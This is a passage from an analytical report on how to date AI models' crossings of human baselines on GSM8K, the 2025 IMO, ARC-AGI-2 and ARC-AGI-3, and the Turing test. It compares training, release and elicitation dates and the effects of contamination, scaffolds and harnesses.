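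Measured by publication date, the interval is between two days and five weeks. Google published PaLM's 58%, which is above 25%, on 4 April, and the 74.4% followed on 6 April. However, Wang and colleagues first posted their paper in March. If that version already contained LaMDA's 27.7%, the entry date is in March and the interval is one to five weeks.

The interval by training date is the least certain. LaMDA passes the mark with 27.7%, and its weights existed by January 2022, when Google published its paper on the model. But OpenAI may have finished training code-davinci-002 before Google finished training LaMDA, in which case code-davinci-002 could have been the first to pass both marks and the interval would again be zero.

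The interval by training date could also be well over a year. With chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues found a GPT-3 engine about as good as LaMDA, which scored around 15%. If self-consistency added the 10.6 points it added for LaMDA, GPT-3 would score almost exactly 25%. If the original GPT-3 weights of May 2020 can reach 25%, the interval is between 13 and 22 months.

Language models covered this distance in a few weeks at most if we go by release or publication dates, but may have taken nearly two years if we go by training dates. In the second case, most of the progress would have gone unnoticed because nobody had yet asked GPT-3 to show its steps and taken a majority vote among its answers. Testing the May 2020 weights this way now would show which account is closer to the truth, but only OpenAI can do that.

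### From 60% to above 90%

GPT-4 was the first released model known to score above 90%. *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives its score as 92.0%, with chain-of-thought prompting and five worked examples. OpenAI published the score on 14 March 2023, the day it released the model.

By release date, the interval from 60% to above 90% is 364 days, from code-davinci-002 to GPT-4. By publication date, it is 342 days, because PaLM's passing score came out 22 days after the release of code-davinci-002. GPT-4's score was published on the day of its release, so the difference comes entirely from the lower threshold.

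Measured by training date, the interval depends on when OpenAI finished each model. GPT-4 is usually dated to August 2022. On that date, the interval could be as short as four and a half months if OpenAI finished code-davinci-002 just before releasing it, or 14 months if OpenAI finished it in July 2021. If GPT-4 also needed later fine-tuning to pass 90%, the weights that passed would date from after August 2022, and the interval could be as long as 20 months.

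| Kind of date | From 25% to 60% | From 60% to above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 to about 22 months | about 4½ to 14 months, or up to 20 if GPT-4 needed later training |
| Release | 0 | 12 months |
| Publication of the score | 2 days to 5 weeks | 11 months |

The upper interval is about the same length by release date as by publication date, and either measure could be longer or shorter than the interval by training date. The lower interval is zero by release date, so it cannot be longer by that measure than by training date. It is longer by publication date than by training date if a single set of weights was the first to pass both marks, and much shorter if the GPT-3 of May 2020 could already reach 25%.

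The publication dates are substitutes for the elicitation dates, which nobody outside the companies knows. OpenAI may have run GSM8K on GPT-4 as soon as training ended in August 2022. The interval from PaLM's published score would then be four or five months instead of eleven.

Mixing the dates gives a still wider spread for the same models and scores. The interval is the same four or five months if it runs from the publication of PaLM's score in April 2022 to the reported end of GPT-4's training, but 20 months if it runs from the earliest plausible training date of code-davinci-002 to GPT-4's release.

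The training date would change much more if an older model proved able to pass 90%. Self-consistency raised code-davinci-002 to 78.0% and PaLM to 74.4%, and no later method is known to have raised either above 90%. If one did, the same weights would have passed both thresholds, and the interval by training date could shrink to zero. OpenAI has since withdrawn code-davinci-002, so its apparent ceiling may partly reflect how little time outsiders had to try new methods on it.

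OpenAI mixed some of GSM8K's training problems into GPT-4's training data, though it reports checking that the test problems were not included. It advises readers to treat GPT-4's score as something between solving a new kind of problem from a few examples and training specifically for the test. This sets GPT-4 apart from code-davinci-002, the model at the other end of the interval, whose training data ended four months before GSM8K came out (although OpenAI wrote the test and had the problems earlier). If an analyst allows only models that were not trained on GSM8K's problems, GPT-4 does not count, and the date for 90% moves to that of a later model whose developer can show that it left them out.

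### If fine-tuned systems count

If fine-tuned systems count, the lower interval starts earlier. Fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 33% without a verifier, so, dated by publication, a system first passed 25% in October 2021. The interval to 60% is then between five and six months, instead of a few weeks at most. The progress from OpenAI's paper to Google's is the same under either rule, but the first half of it does not count if only prompted systems are admitted.

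The release date is little help here because OpenAI published the problems and solutions but not the fine-tuned system. Outsiders who wanted such a system had to train it themselves.

The date for 60% might move too. OpenAI's system with the verifier was only 5 points behind the children, and Cobbe and colleagues had not exhausted their method. With a smaller GPT-3 model of 6 billion parameters, the score rose until the system wrote about 400 solutions per problem, four times the usual number, and then fell. This was apparently because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Taking a vote among the top-rated solutions also improved the score.

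If these changes had added more than 5 points to the large model's score, OpenAI could have announced a crossing when it released the test. The first crossing would then be in October 2021, and the interval from 60% to above 90%, measured by publication date, would be 17 months instead of 11. There is no way to know whether the gain would have been that large. The starting score is also somewhat uncertain, since Wang and colleagues list the same system at 57%. The two scores may cover different problems, because OpenAI's 55% is for the problems the children solved.

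### If the baseline is a competent adult

Nobody has published a proper adult score on GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues offer only an untested opinion that "a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem". If that is right, a careful person could score 98% or more, depending on how many of the dataset's answers are wrong.

The best evidence about adults comes from a later project. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, asked 14 annotators to solve as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes and paid them by the number solved. The annotators solved 4.07 on average. This measures speed rather than accuracy, because an adult who solves four problems in 15 minutes could still get every answer right.

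The same project had a second person solve each newly written problem without seeing the intended answer. Only 1,419 of 2,108 problems passed that stage. Some of the others must have been badly written, and the annotators who wrote or checked them also made mistakes, so the pass rate is not a measure of human accuracy. But it suggests that adults paid to do these problems are not close to perfect under ordinary working conditions.

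With an adult baseline of 90%, GPT-4 would be the first model to cross, in March 2023, and neither PaLM nor code-davinci-002 would have crossed. With a baseline of 95%, GPT-4's 92.0% would fall short. Zhang and colleagues note that reported scores for leading models were above 95% by June 2024, so the published crossing would fall between March 2023 and June 2024. The choice of adult baseline could therefore move the crossing by up to 15 months, more than the choice between release and publication moves any crossing on this test. With a baseline of 98%, mistakes in the answer key would affect the crossing date as much as the models' ability would.

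### Whether the models had memorised the problems

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on the test problems. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI created a new test in the same style, GSM1k. People wrote all 1,205 problems without help from a language model, and the researchers kept the test private.

A lower score on GSM1k would prove little if its problems were harder than GSM8K's, so "A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" compares the two sets in several ways. The problems were matched on number of steps and size of answer. Nineteen people were paid to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group with four from GSM8K, and they succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Given 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than the old, an average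 of 4.36 against 4.07. Two models that were released before GSM8K, or trained on data from before it, did about equally well on both sets, though both were weak at such problems.

Between April and July 2024, researchers ran many models on GSM8K and GSM1k with the same prompt. Some did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, did worse in almost every size and version. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's problems tended to show a larger drop, which suggests that memorization is one cause. The relationship is moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so something else is involved too.

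The leading models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen the test. Their main clue is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Even models that had apparently memorised part of the test could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

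An 8-point drop would undo only some of the crossings. GPT-4 would fall from 92.0% to 84.0%, below the upper mark, but the results for the GPT family suggest that its true drop is much smaller. With a single chain of thought, code-davinci-002 would fall from 63.1% to 55.1%, below the children's score, but with self-consistency it would fall from 78.0% to 70.0% and stay above it. A drop of that size would be surprising for code-davinci-002, because its training data end before GSM8K came out. For the crossings of 2022 and 2023, memorisation is a smaller worry than the quality of the human baseline.

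Memorization is a larger worry for small models released since. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a different check to four open models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. It adds other problems from the same dataset to the prompt and measures how the probability the model assigns to a problem's text changes. The probability usually rises if the dataset is unfamiliar. If it falls, the model may have already memorized the text. For GSM8K, it fell on 21.2% of problems for Gemma-2-2B and on 78.1% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct.

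As a control, the researchers kept the wording and numbers of the GSM8K problems but changed the meaning of the arithmetic operations, and therefore the solutions. On this version the probability never fell for any model. They conclude that neither the format nor the difficulty of GSM8K can explain the original result. That conclusion is a little too strong, because examples of an invented operation teach the model something it could not have known, which would raise the probability anyway. The result still fits the GSM1k finding that some models have partly memorised the test. An analyst who finds that a small recent model beats the children should check it on new problems before recording a date.

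### GSM8K in 2026

GSM8K scores no longer distinguish the best models. Codesota's *GPT-4*, a page on a site that collects scores from many sources, ranks GPT-4's score of 92.0% as 31st of 48 on this test. The ranking is rough, since the page lists that result twice and such sites mix scores from different prompts. The page also dates the score to 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released the model or published its results. The site probably uses the first of the month when it records only the month, and copying that date would shorten the interval between scores of 60% and above 90% by 13 days.

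Researchers still use the test for small models and for experiments on elicitation, where scores have room to rise, but the top models have almost none. If one or two answers in a hundred are wrong in the answer key, a model that solves every problem correctly will score 98% or 99%. It can score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, such as that Tina has 11 cans of soda left.

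## Olympiad mathematics, ARC puzzles and the Turing test

On GSM8K, the first published score above the children's came 22 days after the release of the first model that could beat them. In the four cases below, the two events came in the opposite order, on the same day or many months apart.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the best school mathematicians from more than a hundred countries. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and must write complete proofs, each worth up to 7 points. The top twelfth of contestants receive gold medals, so the lowest gold-medal score is a demanding human baseline. In 2025 that score was 35 of 42 points, the equivalent of five full solutions.

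On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had performed at gold level on the IMO. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the model followed the contestants' rules, with the same two sessions and no internet or other tools. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result from an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The forum post *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* records that both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Google's announcement is the better evidence because only Google had entered officially and the IMO checked only Google's answers.

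Neither company had released its system when it passed the human baseline, so each result had an elicitation date before it had a release date. The systems could hardly have passed sooner, because the IMO selects new problems each year.

However, publicly available models could already do as well with the right scaffold. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest.

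Their scaffold prompts the same frozen model over several rounds. The model writes a proof, then gets a second prompt to review and improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, and it used nearly all of them on the first attempt, so the second round gives it room to continue. Another prompt then has the model act as a strict examiner and list every error or gap. The model revises the proof, and these two steps repeat. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes five separate examinations.

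The table compares this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best one, and people then graded that solution.

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With the scaffold | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% | before the contest |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 85.7% | before the contest |
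| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% | after the contest |

Five full solutions earn 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%. A score of 85.7% is 36 points, so Huang and Yang presumably count one point for partial work on the sixth problem. Without the scaffold, models did not score high enough for a bronze medal.

The first version of the paper appeared in July, soon after the contest, so it cannot have included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. It is also weaker evidence than the later version, because the researchers' own skill may have helped steer the model. In a comment quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, people who appear to be the researchers say that they checked the solutions carefully themselves and would release an automatic version soon. They add that someone without mathematical training would find it hard to get the same score. An analyst who rejects the July result for this reason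 would need a later date, but no later than 1 October 2025, the date on the version with all three models.

MathArena found independent evidence that the scaffold works. After Huang and Yang published their code, MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a new contest for university students, the International Mathematics Competition. The model scored 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Without the scaffold, it scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

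The order of the dates depends on whether the analyst allows the scaffold. If it is allowed, the release date comes first, because a model that could win gold with it was on sale before the contest began. If it isn't, the elicitation date comes first, because nobody outside their companies could use the two systems that crossed the baseline. The elicitation date falls in July 2025 in both cases, provided the analyst accepts Huang and Yang's first run.

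Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* similarly argues that released models had shown much of the necessary ability months earlier, and that Deep Think merely realised this potential. The scaffold result supports that argument. But a lag measured from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would include the wait for the exam, since a model released in spring can't be tested on new IMO problems until July. Testing it on older problems would avoid the wait, but the model might have seen their solutions in training.

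### ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for AI systems, introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a rule is applied. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, a person might see spaceships with particles inside, and the rule moves the particles out through the nose of each ship. In May 2025 the best models solved 3.0% of the puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores under 5% as probably noise.

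Press reports usually give 60% as the average human score. To find the first system above it, an analyst has to distinguish between scores on two sets of 120 puzzles. Anyone can download the public evaluation set, so developers can tune their systems on it. ARC Prize withholds the semi-private set and tests the systems on it, and only those scores count as verified.

| System | Test set | Score | Main model inside, with release date | Date of the result |
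|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq | public, company's claim | above 60% | probably Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 20 November 2025 |
| Poetiq | semi-private, verified | 54% | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | by 9 December 2025 |
| Poetiq | public, company's claim | 75% | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | by 25 December 2025 |
| Johan Land | public, self-measured | 76.1% | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | by 3 February 2026 |
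| Johan Land | semi-private, verified | 72.9% | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 3 February 2026 |

The earliest claim to have beaten the human average came from Poetiq, which builds scaffolds around other companies' AI models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the claim in November. If that version of Poetiq's system used Gemini 3 Pro, the claim came two days after the model's release. But TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports a verified score of only 54%, so the system did not pass the human average on the semi-private set. Poetiq's system with GPT-5.2 later reached 75% on the public set. A caption in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes this as the first time a system passed 60%, although the site had already reported such a claim in November.

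Johan Land, an independent researcher, achieved the first verified score above 60%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that collects up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle. Some come from a model given the grids as text, some from a model given them as an image, and some from programs that a model writes to apply the rule. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates together with their reasoning, and each picks the two it rates most convincing.

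This last step differs from self-consistency, which takes the most common answer. Land found that on the hardest puzzles, most attempts tend to make the same mistake and the right answer is in the minority. On the public set, his judges solved 7 more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have.

Land's system uses models from three companies, so its training date is the day the last necessary model finished training. GPT-5.2 was the newest. It also supplied 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging, so passing the human baseline is mostly attributable to it. Without the scaffold, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the semi-private set, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%.

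Land developed the method on older models during the autumn and submitted the finished system on 15 December, four days after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. ARC Prize announced the score 50 days after he submitted it, so most of the delay between release and publication came after the method was finished. ARC Prize must have run the test between the submission and the announcement, so the lag from release to elicitation is between 4 and 54 days.

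The verified score is about three points below the public one. Land suggests that the unfamiliar puzzles explain some of the gap, but conditions were also worse for the verified run. A privacy setting prevented GPT-5.2 from running and correcting its programs, and OpenAI's servers were unreliable. On the public run, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed and had to be repeated. The verified run cost $38.99 per puzzle, about twice as much as the public one, so a spending limit of $30 per puzzle would have excluded the only run that ARC Prize verified.

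Within days of Land's announcement, an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% without a scaffold from outside Google, up from 45.1% for the earlier preview. Without Land's scaffold, the verified crossing would have come only days later. Outsiders can't tell how much of Google's gain came from new weights and how much from software on its servers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) predicts that the best ideas from outside scaffolds will end up in such software.

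The date of this crossing depends more on the choice of human baseline than on the scaffold. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that anyone solved them all. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that on average about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private puzzle solved it, which puts the human average at 53% or lower. The foundation's paper gives 75%, but the post argues that this figure mostly reflects easier puzzles in the training set.

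| Human baseline | First verified score above it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 53% or slightly lower | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, 54% | by 9 December 2025 |
| 60% | Land's system, 72.9% | 3 February 2026 |
| 75% | updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, about 85% | February 2026 |

The estimate of 53% is the fairest of the three because it is the only one calculated for the puzzles on which ARC Prize verifies AI systems. It is still rough, because its author read the number of solvers off a chart. By this estimate, Poetiq's system is only one percentage point above the human average, which is little more than one puzzle out of 120.

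### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's next test replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible moves, and has to discover by experiment what the moves do and how to win. When the foundation published the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

The score measures how few moves a player needs compared with people. Let h be the human baseline for a level, in moves, and a the number of moves the AI system takes. The score for that level is

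(h/a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If people need 10 moves and the system takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25%. A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. In a game of five levels, a system that finishes only the first four can get at most two thirds of the credit. Thinking between moves costs nothing, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes.

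The final score is the average over all games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra on the semi-private games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline, or from matching the baseline in about 63% of the games and completing no levels in the rest.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why a harness can affect scores so much. In July, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the conversation grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

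OpenAI changed both settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter, ARC Prize's second harness for Astra, uses the same two features. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
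| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with the most reasoning on the Standard harness. It also acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

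Whether Astra crossed a human baseline depends on the harness and the baseline. ARC Prize uses the median number of moves among the people who completed each level, so a player who matches that median on every level scores 100%. Astra falls far short of this on the Standard harness. It comes within a tenth of a point on the Provider Adapter, but scores are capped at 100%, so no system can score above the baseline. The number of moves is a clearer measure. With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and ARC Prize concludes that it surpassed people in efficiency.

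A score of 100% is much better than the average person's, because the median leaves out the many people who got stuck on a level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers finished one public game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra passes that baseline on the Standard harness at the three highest reasoning settings but not at the other three, and on the Provider Adapter at every setting. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, so the average tester might score even lower on the games that Astra played.

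ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models because all of them play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and the adapter gives a model the same advantage without any hints about the games.

Some other harnesses contain such help. In tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that people had built knowledge of particular games into such harnesses, and in April it planned to report official scores without any harness. Under that policy, the 99.9% might never have appeared on the official leaderboard. The foundation now reports both of Astra's results.

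ARC Prize published Astra's results on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released the model to its first customers. ARC Prize must have run the games before reporting the results, so the elicitation date is no later than the release date. OpenAI had described the two settings 36 days earlier, on 29 July, so the method was ready when Astra came out. But GPT-5.6 Sol had been available for 20 days before OpenAI published a better way to run it, and even then it scored 38.3%, below the average tester's estimated score.

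### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge talked to the person and the machine at the same time for five minutes. A machine's *win rate* is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. The human baseline is 50%, because at any higher rate judges choose the machine more often than the person.

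Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

| Model and prompt | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
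| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 27.7% | 42.1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, plain | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23% |

With the plain prompt, neither model reached 50% in either group. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, raising it well above 50% in both groups. Llama's result is less clear because it beat the baseline with the Prolific judges but not with the students, and its overall rate of 56% is not significantly different from 50%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the judges could not reliably tell Llama from a person. Under the stricter definition of a crossing, which requires a score above the baseline, only GPT-4.5 passes convincingly.

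Meta published Llama's weights on 23 July 2024, and Jones and Bergen's paper appeared in March 2025. If Llama's 56% counts as a pass, the lag from release to the first published pass is between seven and just over eight months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, so its lag is about a month at most. Jones and Bergen tested both models in the same experiment, so the elicitation date is much the same for both, but counting Llama's result makes the release date of the first model to pass seven months earlier. The end of Llama's training is unknown, but it cannot be later than July 2024.

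The method was probably available throughout those months. The same researchers had already used a persona prompt with GPT-4 in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), which appeared two months before Llama's release. In that simpler version, each judge talked to one witness, and GPT-4 was taken for a human 54% of the time. This doesn't establish a crossing, because judges may have accepted real people more often. Anyone could have written a similar prompt for Llama in July 2024. But a proper test needs hundreds of people, each of whom can judge only a few games, whereas a program can mark answers on GSM8K or ARC-AGI-2 in seconds.

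An earlier model might have passed too. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, received only the plain prompt in the main experiment, so its 21% score is weak evidence of how it would have done with a persona. The prompt and models were chosen after a trial of seven models and five prompts, in which GPT-4.5 and Llama did best, so GPT-4o may have done worse there if it was included. Retesting GPT-4o with a persona would help settle the question, but it would need new human judges, who may be harder to fool because people in 2026 have talked to chatbots far more than people in early 2025 had.

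### What these lags can't show

The table gives the time from release to the first published result in each case. The full lags, measured from training, are longer, but the training dates are unknown.

| Crossing | Model | Release to published result |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold, companies' own systems | unreleased OpenAI and Google systems | negative: result came first |
| IMO gold, outside scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | unknown, but includes the wait for the contest |
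| ARC-AGI-2, above 60%, public set | Poetiq's system, probably with Gemini 3 Pro | 2 days |
| ARC-AGI-2, above 60%, verified | Land's system, mainly GPT-5.2 | 54 days |
| ARC-AGI-3, human efficiency | GPT-6 Astra | 0 days |
| Turing test, three-party | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 8 months |

An average of these figures would be meaningless because the cases were chosen for having dates that fall in different orders, and a different selection could make almost any lag look typical. The tests are also famous, and many people were trying to score highly on them. The 2025 ARC Prize competition attracted 1,455 teams, so a useful scaffold was likely to appear quickly. On an obscure test, such as translating legal documents, a model might be able to beat professionals for years before anyone tried the right prompt.

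The longest lags are missing because if a model released in 2024 can pass some human baseline and nobody has found out, there is no elicitation date to record. To estimate a typical lag, researchers would have to choose a large set of tests before looking at any results, run old and new models on all of them with the same methods, and, as with unreleased models, keep the cases that have no date yet.

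## Which date answers which question

OpenAI may have finished weights that could beat the children's score on GSM8K as early as the summer of 2021. It released them on 15 March 2022, and on 6 April Google researchers published a passing score from a different model. Each of these could reasonably be called the date of the crossing, and people who agree on the facts may choose different dates because they want to know different things.

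### The case for the training date

The argument for the training date has three premises:

- A crossing is a change in what an AI system can do.
- The weights fix what a language model can do.
- The weights stop changing when training ends.

If all three are true, the crossing happens on the day the developer finishes training the first weights that can pass the human baseline, even if nobody tests them for years.

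One objection to the second premise is that weights alone can't produce a test score. Someone has to write a prompt, choose the tools and decide how much computation to use. On ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% alone, while Johan Land's scaffold, built mainly around that model, scored 72.9%. If the human baseline is 60%, the system that passed it did not exist until Land built it.

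One reply is that the end of training removed the last large obstacle, because weights are much harder to produce than prompts. Once OpenAI had finished training code-davinci-002, anyone with access could have written eight worked examples and a vote-counting script within days. Training a comparable model would have taken much longer.

This reply works well for GSM8K but less well for ARC-AGI-2, where Land spent an autumn developing his scaffold, which needs models from three companies. The argument still holds if we narrow the second premise to the claim that the weights fix what a model can do within stated limits on prompts, tools and computation. But the training date then depends on those limits and is incomplete without them.

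### The case for the release date

The argument for the release date starts from consequences:

- A crossing matters because of what people can then do with the system.
- People outside the developer can't do anything with a model before its release.

An AI system's crossing of a human baseline matters from the system's release date onwards. The release date is also easy to document, and it affects when companies must comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

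Developers use their own models before releasing them. A company might use an unreleased model that has passed the human baseline to speed up its research and finish the next model sooner. The model's passing the baseline would then affect outsiders before they could use it.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires the company to analyse some models that only its own staff use. The rule applies when a model could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model Anthropic has publicly analysed. Anthropic must publish its analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model meets this condition.

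For questions about customers, competitors and workers outside the developer, release is the earliest date that makes sense. A translator, for example, loses no customers directly to a model that only its developer can use. For questions about the developer's own research, the analyst needs the day internal use began, which falls somewhere between training and release. Even Anthropic's rule would give outsiders only a late estimate of that day, because the 30 days run from the company's assessment, not from first use.

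### The case for the elicitation date

The argument for the elicitation date is about evidence:

- Nobody can justifiably claim that a model passes a baseline without a score above it.
- Until someone gets that score from the model, there is no such score.

On this view the crossing dates from the first passing score. This is also the most literal reading of "crossing".

Critics can reply that the date of first elicitation records when people discovered an ability rather than when the model acquired it. Neptune existed long before astronomers identified it in 1846. Similarly, a new prompt can lift a model past the entry and exit thresholds on a single day, which may hide years of progress in training.

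The date can also depend on whether testers use methods they already know. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy. It found that some evaluations had not used basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, which means generating several answers and choosing the best (Anthropic, 2026). Wei and colleagues had published chain-of-thought prompting 33 months earlier. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. But if a model could pass a threshold only by writing out its steps, an evaluation without chain-of-thought prompting would not have shown that it could.

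A defender of the elicitation date can point out that the training date also depends on human knowledge, since a new test of an older model can change it. A dated log can prove when a particular result was elicited.

Elicitation dates are worth recording, but they show only when somebody first had proof of an ability. The model may already have had the ability before the test, and a score from 2024 can be good evidence of what weights from 2022 could do in 2022. An analyst would want the elicitation date to judge, for instance, whether a company reacted quickly once it knew what its model could do.

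### Matching dates to questions

| Question | Date to use |
|---|---|
| How fast are developers building more capable models? | Training date |
| When could a crossing begin to affect users and workers? | Release date or publication of the method, whichever is later |
| What should a developer assume its model can do? | Training date, with a margin for methods that nobody has found yet |
| How does a traversal compare with those in chess or Go? | Training date at both ends, after retro-tests |
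| How long did an ability go unnoticed? | Both training date and elicitation date |

Release dates are an acceptable substitute for training dates when measuring the pace of development, unless the delay between training and release has changed. An analyst who suspects that it has should say how large a change would overturn the conclusion.

Effects on users and workers depend on two dates because people need both a model and a way of using it. Suppose a company releases a model on day R and someone publishes the necessary method on day P. The first day on which any customer could get the result by following published instructions is

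max(R, P).

Customers relying on public methods could first pass the children's score with code-davinci-002 on its release date, 15 March 2022, because chain-of-thought prompting was already public. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on sale before a suitable method was public, so they could first pass the Mathematical Olympiad baseline with it on the day Huang and Yang made a usable version of their scaffold public. A skilled customer might have worked out the method sooner.

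Effects on jobs can come much later, because an employer also has to learn about the method, trust it and be able to afford it. At $38.99 per puzzle, Land's system could cost more than a person, even though it scored above the human average. For labour questions, the later of the two dates is best treated as the start of a period in which effects were possible. Evidence about employment has to come from other sources.

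A fair comparison between language models and game programs treats computation the same way for both. Letting an old language model make 40 attempts at each question is a bit like letting an old chess program search for longer, and the dates for chess come from programs running on the computers of their time. Someone who gives a 2020 language model a budget that nobody would have paid for in 2020 should therefore also consider what a 1980s chess program could do on a modern computer. It is simpler to hold the language model to a budget that was realistic when its developer finished it.

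### What a developer should assume about its model

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release can't wait for an elicitation date, because by the time someone shows that the model has a dangerous ability, thousands of people may have access to it.

Davidson and colleagues explain that improvements made after a model's release matter for governance because many more people can make them than can train a leading model, perhaps in ways that the developer did not expect. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and they estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. New prompts and scaffolds need no training, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model as expensive as GPT-4, that would be less than $500,000 and sometimes less than $5,000.

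They conclude that developers should test for dangerous abilities with the best methods available and treat the results as a lower bound. They also recommend a *safety buffer*, which means putting protections in place before a model reaches the level developers consider dangerous. They add that governments that regulate only large training runs will miss improvements that need little computation.

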